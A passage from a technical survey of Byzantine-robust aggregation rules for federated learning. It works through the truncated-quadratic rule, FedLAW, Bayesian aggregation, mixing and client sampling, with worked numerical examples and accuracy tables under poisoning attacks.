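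Throttle reached only about 60% accuracy under the inner product attack from *Fall of Empires*, while two competing methods that use momentum reached 96% and 94%. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum to narrow the gap, but adding it to Throttle is difficult because a client's running average would then combine gradients from outdated models.

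## Truncated loss and learned weights: dropping distant clients

Wang and colleagues' truncated-quadratic rule ignores the 1000 in the ten-client example, while the Huber rule only limits its influence. Two other recent methods let the server reduce a client's weight to zero or nearly zero. One uses the losses that clients report, and the other estimates the probability that each client is honest. All three methods target Byzantine clients, but they can also discount an honest client with unusual data.

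### The truncated-quadratic rule

The rule replaces the straight part of the Huber loss with a flat one:

$$\phi(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } u \le \tau, \\ \tfrac12 \tau^2 & \text{if } u > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The server looks for the vector $v$ that minimises $\sum_i \phi(\|x_i - v\|)$. Since $\phi$ is flat beyond $\tau$, moving $v$ slightly closer to a distant message doesn't reduce that message's term in the sum, so the message has no influence on small changes to $v$. The flat part also allows the sum to have several local minima, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

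Wang and colleagues search for a minimum by repeating the step

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\|x_i - v\| \le \tau} (x_i - v).$$

Only clients within $\tau$ of the current centre count, each with full weight. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are in range, the centre moves a fraction $m/n$ of the way to their mean.

In the ten-client example, take $\tau = 0.82$, the radius at which the Huber rule returned 1.091. If the centre starts at 1.0, all nine honest values are in range and their pulls cancel. The 1000 is out of range, so the rule drops it and returns exactly 1.0.

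An attacker can move the result further by staying within the radius. From a centre of 1.0, it can send 1.82 and move the result to 1.082. If the server starts the next round from there and the honest values stay the same, the attacker can send 1.90, and over a few rounds the result approaches 1.091. If the server starts from the plain mean instead, the attacker can reach 1.091 in one round by sending 1.91. The largest error is therefore the same as under the Huber rule, but there any very large message causes it, whereas here the attacker has to know roughly where the radius ends.

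### Why the radius has to start wide

A small fixed radius fails if the search starts too far from every client. If the server starts from the plain mean of 100.9 with $\tau = 0.82$, no client is in range, so the centre never moves. Centered clipping would still move slowly towards the honest values from the same starting point.

Wang and colleagues avoid this in Theorem 3 by using the same radius as in their theorem for the Huber rule. The squared radius is $\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\|v - \bar{x}\|^2 + V\right)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the honest mean and $V$ the honest spread, so the radius shrinks as the centre $v$ gets closer to the honest mean. The ten-client example, starting from the plain mean, develops as follows.

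| Steps taken | Centre | Radius for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.9 | 300 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

At every step, the attacker is out of range and the honest clients are in range. In general, this radius can exclude honest clients, but always fewer than $f$, because the squared distances of all the honest clients from the centre add up to exactly $f\tau^2$, so $f$ of them can't all be farther away than $\tau$. With a single attacker, the rule therefore never drops an honest client.

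The theorem states that after $k$ steps the distance from the honest mean is at most

$$a^k\,\|v_0 - \bar{x}\| + \frac{\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)V}}{1-a}, \qquad a = \delta + \sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

When one client in ten is an attacker, $a$ is 0.4, so the first term shrinks by 60% per step. When four in ten are attackers, $a$ is 0.89, and when half are, $a$ reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. After enough steps the rule is (f, κ)-robust with the same proved coefficient as the Huber rule, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer truncation. The argument for truncation is how it behaves when false messages are far away.

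Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for training that covers non-convex losses and clients that send momentum. It bounds the lasting squared gradient by $36\kappa G^2$, where $G$ limits the differences between honest clients. No method can guarantee less than $\delta G^2/4$. They call their rule order-optimal because both bounds grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, but the constants are far apart. When one client in ten is an attacker, the bounds are $36G^2$ and $0.025G^2$.

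### Estimating the radius

In practice, the server has access to neither $\bar{x}$ nor $V$, so Wang and colleagues estimate both. They use the coordinate-wise median for the honest mean $\bar{x}$. To estimate the spread $V$, the server computes the median absolute deviation (MAD) for each parameter, which is the median distance of the values from their median, and adds up the squared MADs. The server also needs a value for $\delta$. If the true number of attackers is unknown, they recommend assuming the largest number that the rule can tolerate.

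In the ten-client example, the median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.25, so the estimate of $V$ is 0.0625, close to the true 0.067. With the centre at 1.0, the estimated radius is 0.76, and the true values give 0.77. On handwritten digits, the rule was about as accurate with the estimated radius as with the true one.

However, attackers can shrink the estimated radius by sending ordinary values. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.3, and three attackers all send 1.0. The true radius of about 0.31 would keep every honest client. But the attackers' values reduce the MAD to 0.1 and the estimated radius to 0.15, so the server drops the honest clients at 0.7, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3. The result is still 1.0, but only because the dropped values are symmetric.

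### Tests of the truncated-quadratic rule

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with six others on the tests used for the Huber rule. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for MNIST with half of the data sorted by label and seven of the 20 clients Byzantine.

| Attack | Truncated-quadratic | Huber | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
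| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.5 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Bit flipping | 95.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 83.6 |
| Inner product manipulation | 96.5 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| Label flipping | 96.8 | 86.9 | 96.5 | 92.9 |
| Copies of one honest client | 94.1 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.1 |

The truncated-quadratic rule's lowest accuracy was 91.5%, while the next best rule, a version of Krum, fell to 65.0% under its worst attack. The advantage persisted when the clients' data was more heterogeneous. With six attackers and 70% of the data sorted by label, the truncated-quadratic rule stayed above 92% under every attack, while inner product manipulation reduced the trimmed mean to 15.5% and the coordinate-wise median to 9.2%.

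The Huber rule beat the truncated-quadratic rule under the two attacks in which every Byzantine client sends an ordinary-looking message, including with five and six attackers. This may be because identical messages shrink the estimated spread, as in the example above. An honest client outside the radius keeps a limited influence under the Huber rule but none under truncation.

Inner product manipulation was a favourable test for truncation because the false messages were outliers. With seven attackers, each false message was −5.6 times the honest mean. Wang and colleagues chose a large multiplier because at the −0.1 used in some earlier work, the messages are not outliers and the plain mean can handle them. They did not test an attacker that adjusts its messages to stay just inside the radius.

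On CIFAR-10, 25 clients trained a ResNet-20 network with 40% of the data sorted by label. With two, three or four attackers, the truncated-quadratic rule's accuracy under its worst attack was between 67% and 68%. The next best rule's worst result fell from 59.9% with two attackers to 53.3% with four. Other rules did better under some attacks. The geometric median was slightly better under bit flipping with two attackers, at 68.6% against 67.4%, and the Huber rule was better under "A Little Is Enough" with four, at 70.7% against 69.1%.

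Wang and colleagues also tested mixed attacks. In one test, six Byzantine clients each used a different attack, and in another, twelve of the 25 clients were Byzantine, with two clients using each attack. The truncated-quadratic rule was the most accurate in both. They also tested on Fashion-MNIST with the same training settings as on MNIST, and describe their rule as better in most cases across the three datasets.

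### Learnable aggregation weights

A server can also judge clients by their losses. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, make the clients' weights part of the training problem. Their method, FedLAW, is meant for federations with a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks. It looks for the model $\theta$ and weights $w$ that solve

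$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(\theta) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le t,$$

and with at most $s$ weights above zero. Without the cap $t$, the lowest total would come from giving all the weight to the client with the lowest loss, and an attacker could win it by reporting a loss of zero.

If the server sets $s = n-f$ and $t = 1/(n-f)$, then $n-f$ weights must add up to 1 and none can exceed $1/(n-f)$, so each of them must equal $1/(n-f)$. The other $f$ clients get a weight of zero. In the ten-client example, nine clients get a weight of 1/9 and one gets zero.

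Parsa and colleagues use these settings in their proof of robustness, but the only thing left to learn is which clients to exclude. That is a little odd, because they criticise earlier defences for giving the remaining clients equal weights, which may leave some labels underrepresented. The server needs a higher cap to correct such an imbalance, but a higher cap also allows more weight for an attacker that escapes exclusion.

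### How FedLAW chooses the weights

Each training round takes two exchanges with the clients. The server first sends out the model and receives a gradient $g_i$ from each client. It takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the trial model. The clients reply with their loss $\ell_i$ and gradient $\tilde{g}_i$ at that model. The server then computes a score for each client:

$$h_i = w_i + \beta\,\Big(\alpha\; g_i \cdot \sum_{j} w_j \tilde{g}_j \;-\; \ell_i\Big),$$

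where $\alpha$ is the step size for the model and $\beta$ the step size for the weights. It keeps the $s$ highest scores and finds the permitted weights closest to them. Finally, it goes back to the original model and repeats the step with the new weights.

The product in the middle is positive if the client's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the weighted gradient at the trial model. This term helps against a client that reverses its gradient but reports a normal loss. In tests on MNIST, a version that used only losses took longer to exclude such clients. A client that trains on false labels usually also has a high loss, so both parts of the score count against it.

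This product also grows with the gradient's length, so FedLAW needs a separate limit on length. If the ten values in the running example are gradients and the attacker sends 1000 both times, the attacker's product is by far the largest, and the server would drop an honest client instead of the attacker. The theory assumes that no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one, and Parsa and colleagues suggest enforcing this by clipping.

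Even with clipping, the loss can outweigh the gradient's direction in the score. Suppose each honest client has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-c_i)^2$, with gradients from 0.6 to 1.4 as before. The attacker sends −1.4 in both exchanges and reports a loss of 0.43, the same as the middle honest client's. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and equal starting weights, the bracket in the score is about −0.53 for the attacker and −0.78 for the honest client at 1.4, which has the highest loss. The server therefore drops that honest client and keeps the attacker, and the combined gradient is 0.69 instead of 1.0.

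Parsa and colleagues expect honest clients' losses to be much closer together than this, and they measured only small differences even with very uneven data. They recommend discarding suspiciously low reports. In their tests, attackers that sent misleading gradients delayed their exclusion by understating their losses, but didn't prevent it.

### What the theorems guarantee

FedLAW's robustness theorem bounds the distance between the expected result and the true honest gradient. The bound depends on the differences between honest clients' losses and gradients, and on sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. If the bound is smaller than the length of the true gradient, the result also points in roughly the right direction.

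That condition is hard to meet in a large federation because the limit grows with the number of attackers, not just their share. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, the terms due to gradient differences add up to more than 32 times the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. The guarantee on direction would therefore require that distance to be at most about 3% of the length of the mean gradient. Clients with noticeably different data would rarely have gradients that similar, so the theorem probably doesn't explain why the method works in the experiments.

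A second theorem shows that the weights settle if $\beta$ shrinks suitably during training, and that the model approaches a neighbourhood of a solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the remaining bias and variance of the server's result. For strongly convex losses, the solution is the best model for the weights FedLAW has learned, but it may not be a good model for a client whose weight is zero.

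### Tests of FedLAW

The experiments used 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were Byzantine. Parsa and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups and sent each training example to the group for its label with probability 0.6 or 0.9. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for MNIST with the more uneven data (probability 0.9) and 40% Byzantine clients. The "double" attack combines other attacks.

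| Attack | FedLAW | Bulyan | Centered clipping | Huber | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.5 | 87.5 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 10.0 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 33.9 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Double | 87.5 | 85.5 | 10.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 70.1 | 21.2 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 84.2 |

FedLAW was best or tied for best under four of the five attacks. Under "A Little Is Enough", it lost to both centered clipping and the plain mean. The false gradients in this attack are close to the honest average, so the server has little reason to exclude them based on their direction. Parsa and colleagues argue that this closeness also makes such an attack weak, and the plain mean's 84.2% supports this. But FedLAW fell to 70.1%, so its choice of clients probably did some harm too.

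On CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under label flipping with the less uneven data, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. Under reversed gradients with the more uneven data, it reached 59.4%, about three percentage points more than the next best method. The second exchange adds communication in each round, but Parsa and colleagues found that FedLAW was still more accurate after the same total number of exchanges.

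### Bayesian robust aggregation

Both the truncated-quadratic rule and FedLAW need an estimate of the number of attackers. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, estimate it from the messages instead. They start from a simple but expensive rule: examine every group of $n-f$ clients, choose the one whose messages are closest to their own mean, and return that mean. In the ten-client example, the best group is the nine honest clients, so the result is 1.0. Karakulev and colleagues prove that this rule is (f, κ)-robust with

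$$\kappa = 4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

or 4.5 for one attacker in ten. But with eight attackers among 20 clients, the server would have to examine 125,970 groups.

Their method replaces the choice of a group with a probability $\pi_i$ that each client is honest. The server repeatedly computes a centre and a variance in which each client counts according to its probability:

$$v = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i x_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i \|x_i - v\|^2}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

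It then updates the probabilities:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \left(1 + \frac{n - \sum_j \pi_j}{\sum_j \pi_j}\cdot\frac{1}{p(x_i)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the density of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ at the client's distance from $v$. A client far from the centre has a density near zero, so its probability is near zero too. A client with a probability of 0.8 has 80% of the weight of one that is certainly honest. The estimated number of attackers is $n - \sum_i \pi_i$, so nobody has to supply it.

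The published algorithm starts every probability at 1, but the formula then leaves them all at 1, so a working implementation has to start them slightly lower. The formula also compares the density with 1, so multiplying all the models by a constant would change the probabilities. The proof of robustness covers the original choice of a group and doesn't extend to this approximation.

Karakulev and colleagues tested the Bayesian method with 20 clients. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients sending reversed updates at four times their normal size, the method reached 88% accuracy. Multi-Krum did equally well, but it was given the number of updates to keep. The geometric median reached 74% to 78%, and the plain mean 10%. Under a backdoor attack by the same share of clients, the attackers' trigger worked on 8% of images with the Bayesian method and multi-Krum, and on at least 96% with the other rules.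 The Bayesian method also handled up to nine attackers that sent honest updates in some rounds. Without attackers, it was as accurate as the plain mean.

The Bayesian method did less well when attackers flipped their labels. With 40% of clients attacking on CIFAR-10, it reached 88%, while both medians and the trimmed mean reached 90% or 91%. The tests didn't include inner product manipulation or "A Little Is Enough". The method treats each round separately, so Karimireddy and colleagues' result about rules without memory applies unless the clients send momentum.

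### Honest clients with rare data

All these methods treat a client that differs from the rest as a possible attacker. Suppose the client that sent 1.4 in the ten-client example is a hospital whose patients have a disease the other hospitals rarely see, and it sends 10.4 instead. The honest mean rises to 2.0. With the radius from Theorem 3, the truncated-quadratic rule would keep this client, because its value increases the honest spread and therefore the radius.

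A server that estimates the radius would drop the unusual client. The median is still 1.05 and the MAD is still 0.25, since neither changes when the ninth of ten values moves further out. Starting from the plain mean, the server includes this client for two steps, but then the radius becomes too small to include it and the result settles at 0.95. The error is 1.05, which (f, κ)-robustness permits even with the smallest possible κ.

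The Huber rule would give the unusual client some influence, but no more than it gives the attacker. With a radius of 0.8, it would return 1.15 if the attacker sent 1000. If the attacker sent −1000, the two clients' pulls would cancel and the result would be 0.95 again.

Exclusion can also reinforce itself during training. As the model improves for the remaining clients, their gradients shrink, while the dropped client's gradient stays large, so it looks even more unusual. FedLAW may make this worse, because a model trained without the client's data is likely to have a high loss on that data. The score also includes the current weight, so if the remaining clients have equal weights, a dropped client starts $1/(n-f)$ behind them. It has to make up the difference through its gradient and loss, which becomes harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Parsa and colleagues found that the weights typically settled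 within the first 20 rounds.

FedLAW sometimes excludes honest clients. Under the double attack on CIFAR-10, with the more uneven data and 80 Byzantine clients, it caught 89.9% of the attackers, and 84.8% of the clients it excluded were Byzantine. It therefore excluded about 13 of the 120 honest clients and missed about eight attackers. When a server excludes exactly $f$ clients, it excludes one honest client for every attacker it misses.

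Parsa and colleagues consider these mistakes less important when most clients are honest. That is reasonable in their experiment, where each label was concentrated in a group of 20 clients, so the rest of the group could usually make up for a lost member. It is less reasonable if only one hospital has records of a disease. Average accuracy would hardly show the loss, because the disease would also be rare in the test data. In a small federation, the operator could at least check which clients keep getting zero weight and ask them about their data.

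## How the rules compare under attack, and when the plain mean does better

Most test results so far come from people who proposed one of the rules they were comparing. Rankings from outsiders' comparisons are less stable. A rule that works when clients have similar data may fail when they don't, and under some weak attacks the plain mean beats most of its replacements.

### Eight rules on the same images

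Li and colleagues tested eight robust rules with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, in the same set-up where the plain mean collapsed. Two of the eight rules are their own, so they aren't fully neutral. One of these, ClippedClustering, clips the updates to their median length, sorts them into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. In the tests with unlike data, each client had an uneven mix of labels, with some classes missing. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. "IPM" stands for inner product manipulation, and the number after it is the multiplier.

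| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, IPM 0.5 | Similar data, IPM 100 | Unlike data, no attack | Unlike data, IPM 0.5 | Unlike data, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.4 | 81.2 | 10.0 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 68.0 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
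| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 51.3 | 35.0 | 81.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping | 82.2 | 81.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 80.2 | 67.8 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.6 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 64.5 |

When clients' data differed, Krum and the coordinate-wise median did no better than guessing even with every client honest, and the geometric median did only slightly better. The trimmed mean reached 81.0%, but it probably did so without trimming anything, since its accuracy on MNIST without attackers equalled the plain mean's to two decimal places in all four settings.

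Centered clipping also behaved much like the plain mean. On MNIST with similar data and FedSGD, the two were within 0.01 percentage points without an attack and under four of the six attacks. The clipping radius was probably too wide to affect ordinary updates, and certainly too wide to stop very large ones. A smaller radius might have given a very different result. On CIFAR-10 with unlike data, centered clipping reached 53.4% without an attack and 80.2% under a weak one, which suggests results can vary a lot from run to run.

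The ranking also changed with the number of local steps. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack with similar CIFAR-10 data and FedSGD, accuracy fell to 10% for the plain mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering. Only an older version of ClippedClustering, without the clipping, did better, at 77.5%. When clients took 50 local steps per round, every rule, including the plain mean, finished between 75% and 79%. Li and colleagues found that honest updates then pointed in almost the same direction, so there was little variation among them to disguise malicious updates.

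No rule did well under every attack, so a ranking depends on which attacks the testers include. González and colleagues built a stricter measure into ByzFL, their software library. ByzFL runs every attack on a list, records the best accuracy the rule reaches under each one, and reports the lowest of these. It can also tune an attack to the rule by searching for the multiplier that moves the result furthest from the honest mean. The measure uses peak accuracy, so it overrates a model that learns well and then collapses.

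González and colleagues illustrate the measure with a trimmed mean, which did well under a tuned version of "A Little Is Enough" but poorly under two other attacks. They don't rank the rules. In the tests by Li and colleagues with similar CIFAR-10 data and FedSGD, the geometric median's lowest final accuracy was 22.6%, higher than that of the other seven rules, although it was the least accurate of the eight without an attack.

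### Hospitals of unequal size

A newer comparison, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), uses real hospital data and comes from an author with no rule of his own. It tests the plain mean and seven robust rules on heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. Each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. The study is a preprint and uses simple linear models, but it includes more than 54,000 training runs.

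Some rules don't work with only four clients. Krum needs at least five to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. With four clients and one attacker, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, so it is identical to the median. With two attackers among the four, none of the rules is valid.

Weighting hospitals by their amount of data causes a different problem. One centre holds 53.4% of the skin images, so the other five together cannot outweigh its pull on the weighted geometric median, which always equals that centre's model. The same is true of the weighted median. The other five centres have no influence even without an attack, and the large centre has complete control if it turns Byzantine. Weighted centered clipping also collapsed when this centre attacked.

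Malkani also separated two kinds of damage that most tests mix together, the harm from a Byzantine hospital's false updates and the harm from losing its honest data. He measured the second by training the same models without that hospital. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, the rules that gave every centre equal weight lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because of the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. The rules that depended on the weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack.

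On the heart data, leaving out the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while its false updates changed accuracy by between +0.3 and −2.6 points. No aggregation rule can recover data that a client never contributes. Some of the accuracy losses that other studies attribute to weak rules, especially when clients' data differ, may therefore come from missing data.

The unweighted robust rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. On the heart data, that was the Swiss hospital, the smallest, with 6% of the training records. On the other two datasets, the larger institutions tended to get the least influence, so robust rules can disadvantage large members as well as small ones.

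### Why unlike data leaves an error that no rule can remove

The ambiguity that sets the smallest possible κ also limits a whole training run. Suppose nine of ten clients have the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, the tenth has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and all ten follow the protocol exactly with no sampling noise. If the tenth client is Byzantine and only pretends to have its data, the best model for the honest clients is 0. If the tenth client is honest and one of the other nine is Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients is 1/9.

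The server receives the same messages in every round of both cases, so it ends with the same model. That model must be at least 1/18 away from the right answer in one of the two cases, however long training lasts.

The smallest possible squared gradient in the worse case is $(1/18)^2$, or about 0.003. In the second case, the honest gradients have an average squared distance $G^2$ of 8/81 from their mean, so the unavoidable error is $G^2/32$. With $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$, the same argument gives

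$$\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2,$$

which is slightly more than the lower limit of $\delta G^2/4$ mentioned with the truncated-quadratic rule. If the method must also be exactly right whenever the honest clients agree, it has to return 0 here. The squared error in the second case is then $(1/9)^2$, or $G^2/8$, which matches the smallest possible κ for one attacker in ten.

Some rules come closer to this limit than others. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the proved formulas for κ for the older rules. The table below shows these formulas evaluated for two shares of attackers, along with the coefficient that Wang and colleagues proved for the Huber and truncated-quadratic rules.

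| Rule | κ with 1% Byzantine | κ with 10% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Huber or truncated-quadratic | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Smallest possible | 0.01 | 0.125 |

When attackers are few, the coefficients of the trimmed mean, the Huber rule and the truncated-quadratic rule shrink roughly in proportion to the share of attackers, as the lower limit does. The coefficients of Krum and the medians don't shrink this way, because the output of these rules can differ from the honest mean even when nobody attacks. All these coefficients are only upper bounds, and those for the Huber and truncated-quadratic rules assume the ideal radius.

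The lower limit applies when all clients must share a whole model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), clients share only the part that turns an input into a list of features. Each client fits its own final layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and the server applies a robust rule to the gradients of the shared part. If the same features suit every honest client, the honest clients' gradients differ only because of estimation errors, which shrink with more training and more data per client.

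Toso and colleagues prove an error bound with no lasting term due to heterogeneity. They assume that every honest client has enough data and fits its final layer perfectly in each round. They also assume that one set of features suits every client, which may not hold for a hospital whose patients have an unusual disease.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

A server can also reduce the differences between honest updates before it applies a robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed after centered clipping, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages. Groups of two roughly halve the squared spread of the honest values. In the earlier example where honest clients send −1 or 1 at random, about half of the pairs average to 0, so with many clients the median is usually 0 instead of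 −1 or 1.

The drawback is that one Byzantine client can corrupt the average of its whole group. There are only $n/s$ groups, and $f$ attackers can corrupt $f$ of them. A rule that needs an honest majority of groups therefore requires

$$\frac{n}{s} > 2f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2s}.$$

Grouping clients in pairs lowers the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25. Ten clients form five pairs. Two attackers can corrupt at most two pairs, which the median can tolerate. Three attackers can corrupt three pairs, and a random shuffle puts them in three different pairs two-thirds of the time. Without bucketing, the median would tolerate four attackers. Malkani points out that one attacker among four hospitals already reaches the 0.25 limit, and that six hospitals with one attacker form only three groups.

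Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids this loss of tolerance. For each message $x_k$, the server finds the $n-f$ messages closest to it, including $x_k$ itself, and replaces it with their average:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in N_k} x_i.$$

The server then applies a robust rule to $y_1, \dots, y_n$. There are still $n$ vectors, and only $f$ of them belong to Byzantine clients.

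In the ten-client example with $f = 1$, the nine values closest to any honest value are the nine honest ones, so all nine honest clients get the mixed value 1.0, while the attacker gets about 112. The median of the mixed values is exactly 1.0, compared with 1.05 for the original values.

Mixing can keep the value from the hospital with rare data, which the truncated-quadratic rule with an estimated radius dropped, depending on what the attacker sends. In the earlier example, this hospital sends 10.4 and the honest mean is 2.0. If the attacker sends 1000, each honest client's nine nearest values include 10.4, and the median of the mixed values is 2.0. If the attacker sends −1, that value is closer to the ordinary clients' values than 10.4 is, so their mixed values include the attacker's value and exclude the hospital's, and the median is 0.73.

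Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove that if the original rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives a coefficient of at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. With 1% Byzantine clients, mixing lowers Krum's coefficient from 6.1 to at most about 0.57. With 10%, the bound is 6.9, no better than Krum's 6.8 without mixing, so the proof shows no benefit. The server also has to compare every pair of messages, as it does for Krum, and it needs a value for $f$.

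### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing all use an estimate $\hat f$ of the number of Byzantine clients. Chen and colleagues study what happens when this estimate is wrong. If it is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large, as in the earlier example where the trimmed mean received two false values but discarded only one.

An estimate that is too high does less damage, but its cost doesn't go away with more training. Suppose six of ten clients send 0 and four send 1, and the server uses a rule designed for up to four attackers. The six zeros might be the only honest messages, so the rule has to return 0. If all ten clients are in fact honest, the right answer is 0.4, and the rule has ignored four honest clients. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that any rule designed for $\hat f$ attackers has a coefficient of at least

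$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when there are actually $f \le \hat f$. With ten clients and one attacker, this is 0.125 if the server guesses correctly and 0.8 if it assumes four. They also prove that the lasting error in training can be at least this coefficient times $G^2$, so the cost of caution depends on how much the honest clients' data differ.

They tested this using a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The Byzantine clients sent large random vectors. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

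| Assumed number of attackers | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very unlike data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very unlike data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training. Assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points when clients had similar data, but by 22 when their data were very different. Wang and colleagues' advice to assume the largest number of attackers the rule can tolerate therefore seems sound for similar data, but it could greatly reduce accuracy when the data are very different.

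When the clients' data differed greatly and the server assumed four attackers, the model was more accurate with four actual attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). This is probably because the trimmed mean discards eight of the 16 values for each parameter whether or not anyone attacks. If four of the 16 are extreme random numbers, it keeps eight of the 12 honest values, but if nobody attacks, it keeps only eight of 16. Attackers who sent less extreme values would do more harm.

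### Sampling some of the clients in each round

When the server samples clients at random, the share of attackers varies from round to round. Allouah and colleagues calculate how many clients the server should sample so that, with probability $p$, it can find a limit below half of the sample that the attackers don't exceed in any of $T$ rounds. It is enough to sample about

$$\hat n = \frac{2\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{\ln\!\big(1/(4\delta(1-\delta))\big)} + 2$$

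clients, or all of them if the federation is smaller than that. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 26 clients if a tenth are Byzantine, 57 if a fifth are, and about 600 if two-fifths are. The number of rounds has little effect. Tripling it to 1,500 raises the first figure from 26 to 29.

A small sample also forces the server to overestimate the number of attackers in most rounds. With 15 Byzantine clients among 150 and a sample of 26, a round includes between two and three attackers on average, but Allouah and colleagues set the limit at 11 to cover the worst round. In a round with three attackers, the result of Chen and colleagues gives a κ of at least 11/12, compared with 3/20 if the limit were set at three.

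A larger sample brings the assumed share of Byzantine clients closer to the true share. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues find that sampling about 20% is enough for the lasting error to reach the best possible order. Larger samples bring little further improvement, whereas without attackers they continue to reduce the main part of the error.

In a test on handwritten characters from 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, the server used a trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives 57, so it seems conservative by a factor of about two.

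Sampling also makes client momentum less useful, because a phone that takes part only a few times during training can't build up a running average of recent gradients. Allouah and colleagues therefore don't use momentum, and noise adds to the lasting error in their bound. It is still an open question whether a method can avoid this extra error when the server samples clients.

### When the plain mean does better

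Everything so far assumes that an attacker can send any vector. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study attackers who can change only the labels in their own data, as in label flipping. Their example is users who mark spam as legitimate mail while a company trains a spam filter. Qing Ling, a co-author, also helped develop RSA.

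Suppose the tenth client in the ten-client example can send only a value in the honest range, rather than 1000. If it sends 1.4, the plain mean is 1.04, while the median and the trimmed mean are both 1.05. The plain mean is closer to the honest average of 1.0 because it uses every honest value and gives the false one only a tenth of the weight. It remains closer for false values between 1.4 and 1.5, but above 1.5 it is further away than the other two.

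The theorem for the plain mean rests on the same reasoning. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean. If a share $\delta$ of the clients have poisoned data, the plain mean is at most $\delta A$ away from the honest mean. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient that remains after long training is then of order $\delta^2 A^2$. They also prove that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee less than the order of

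$$\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2),$$

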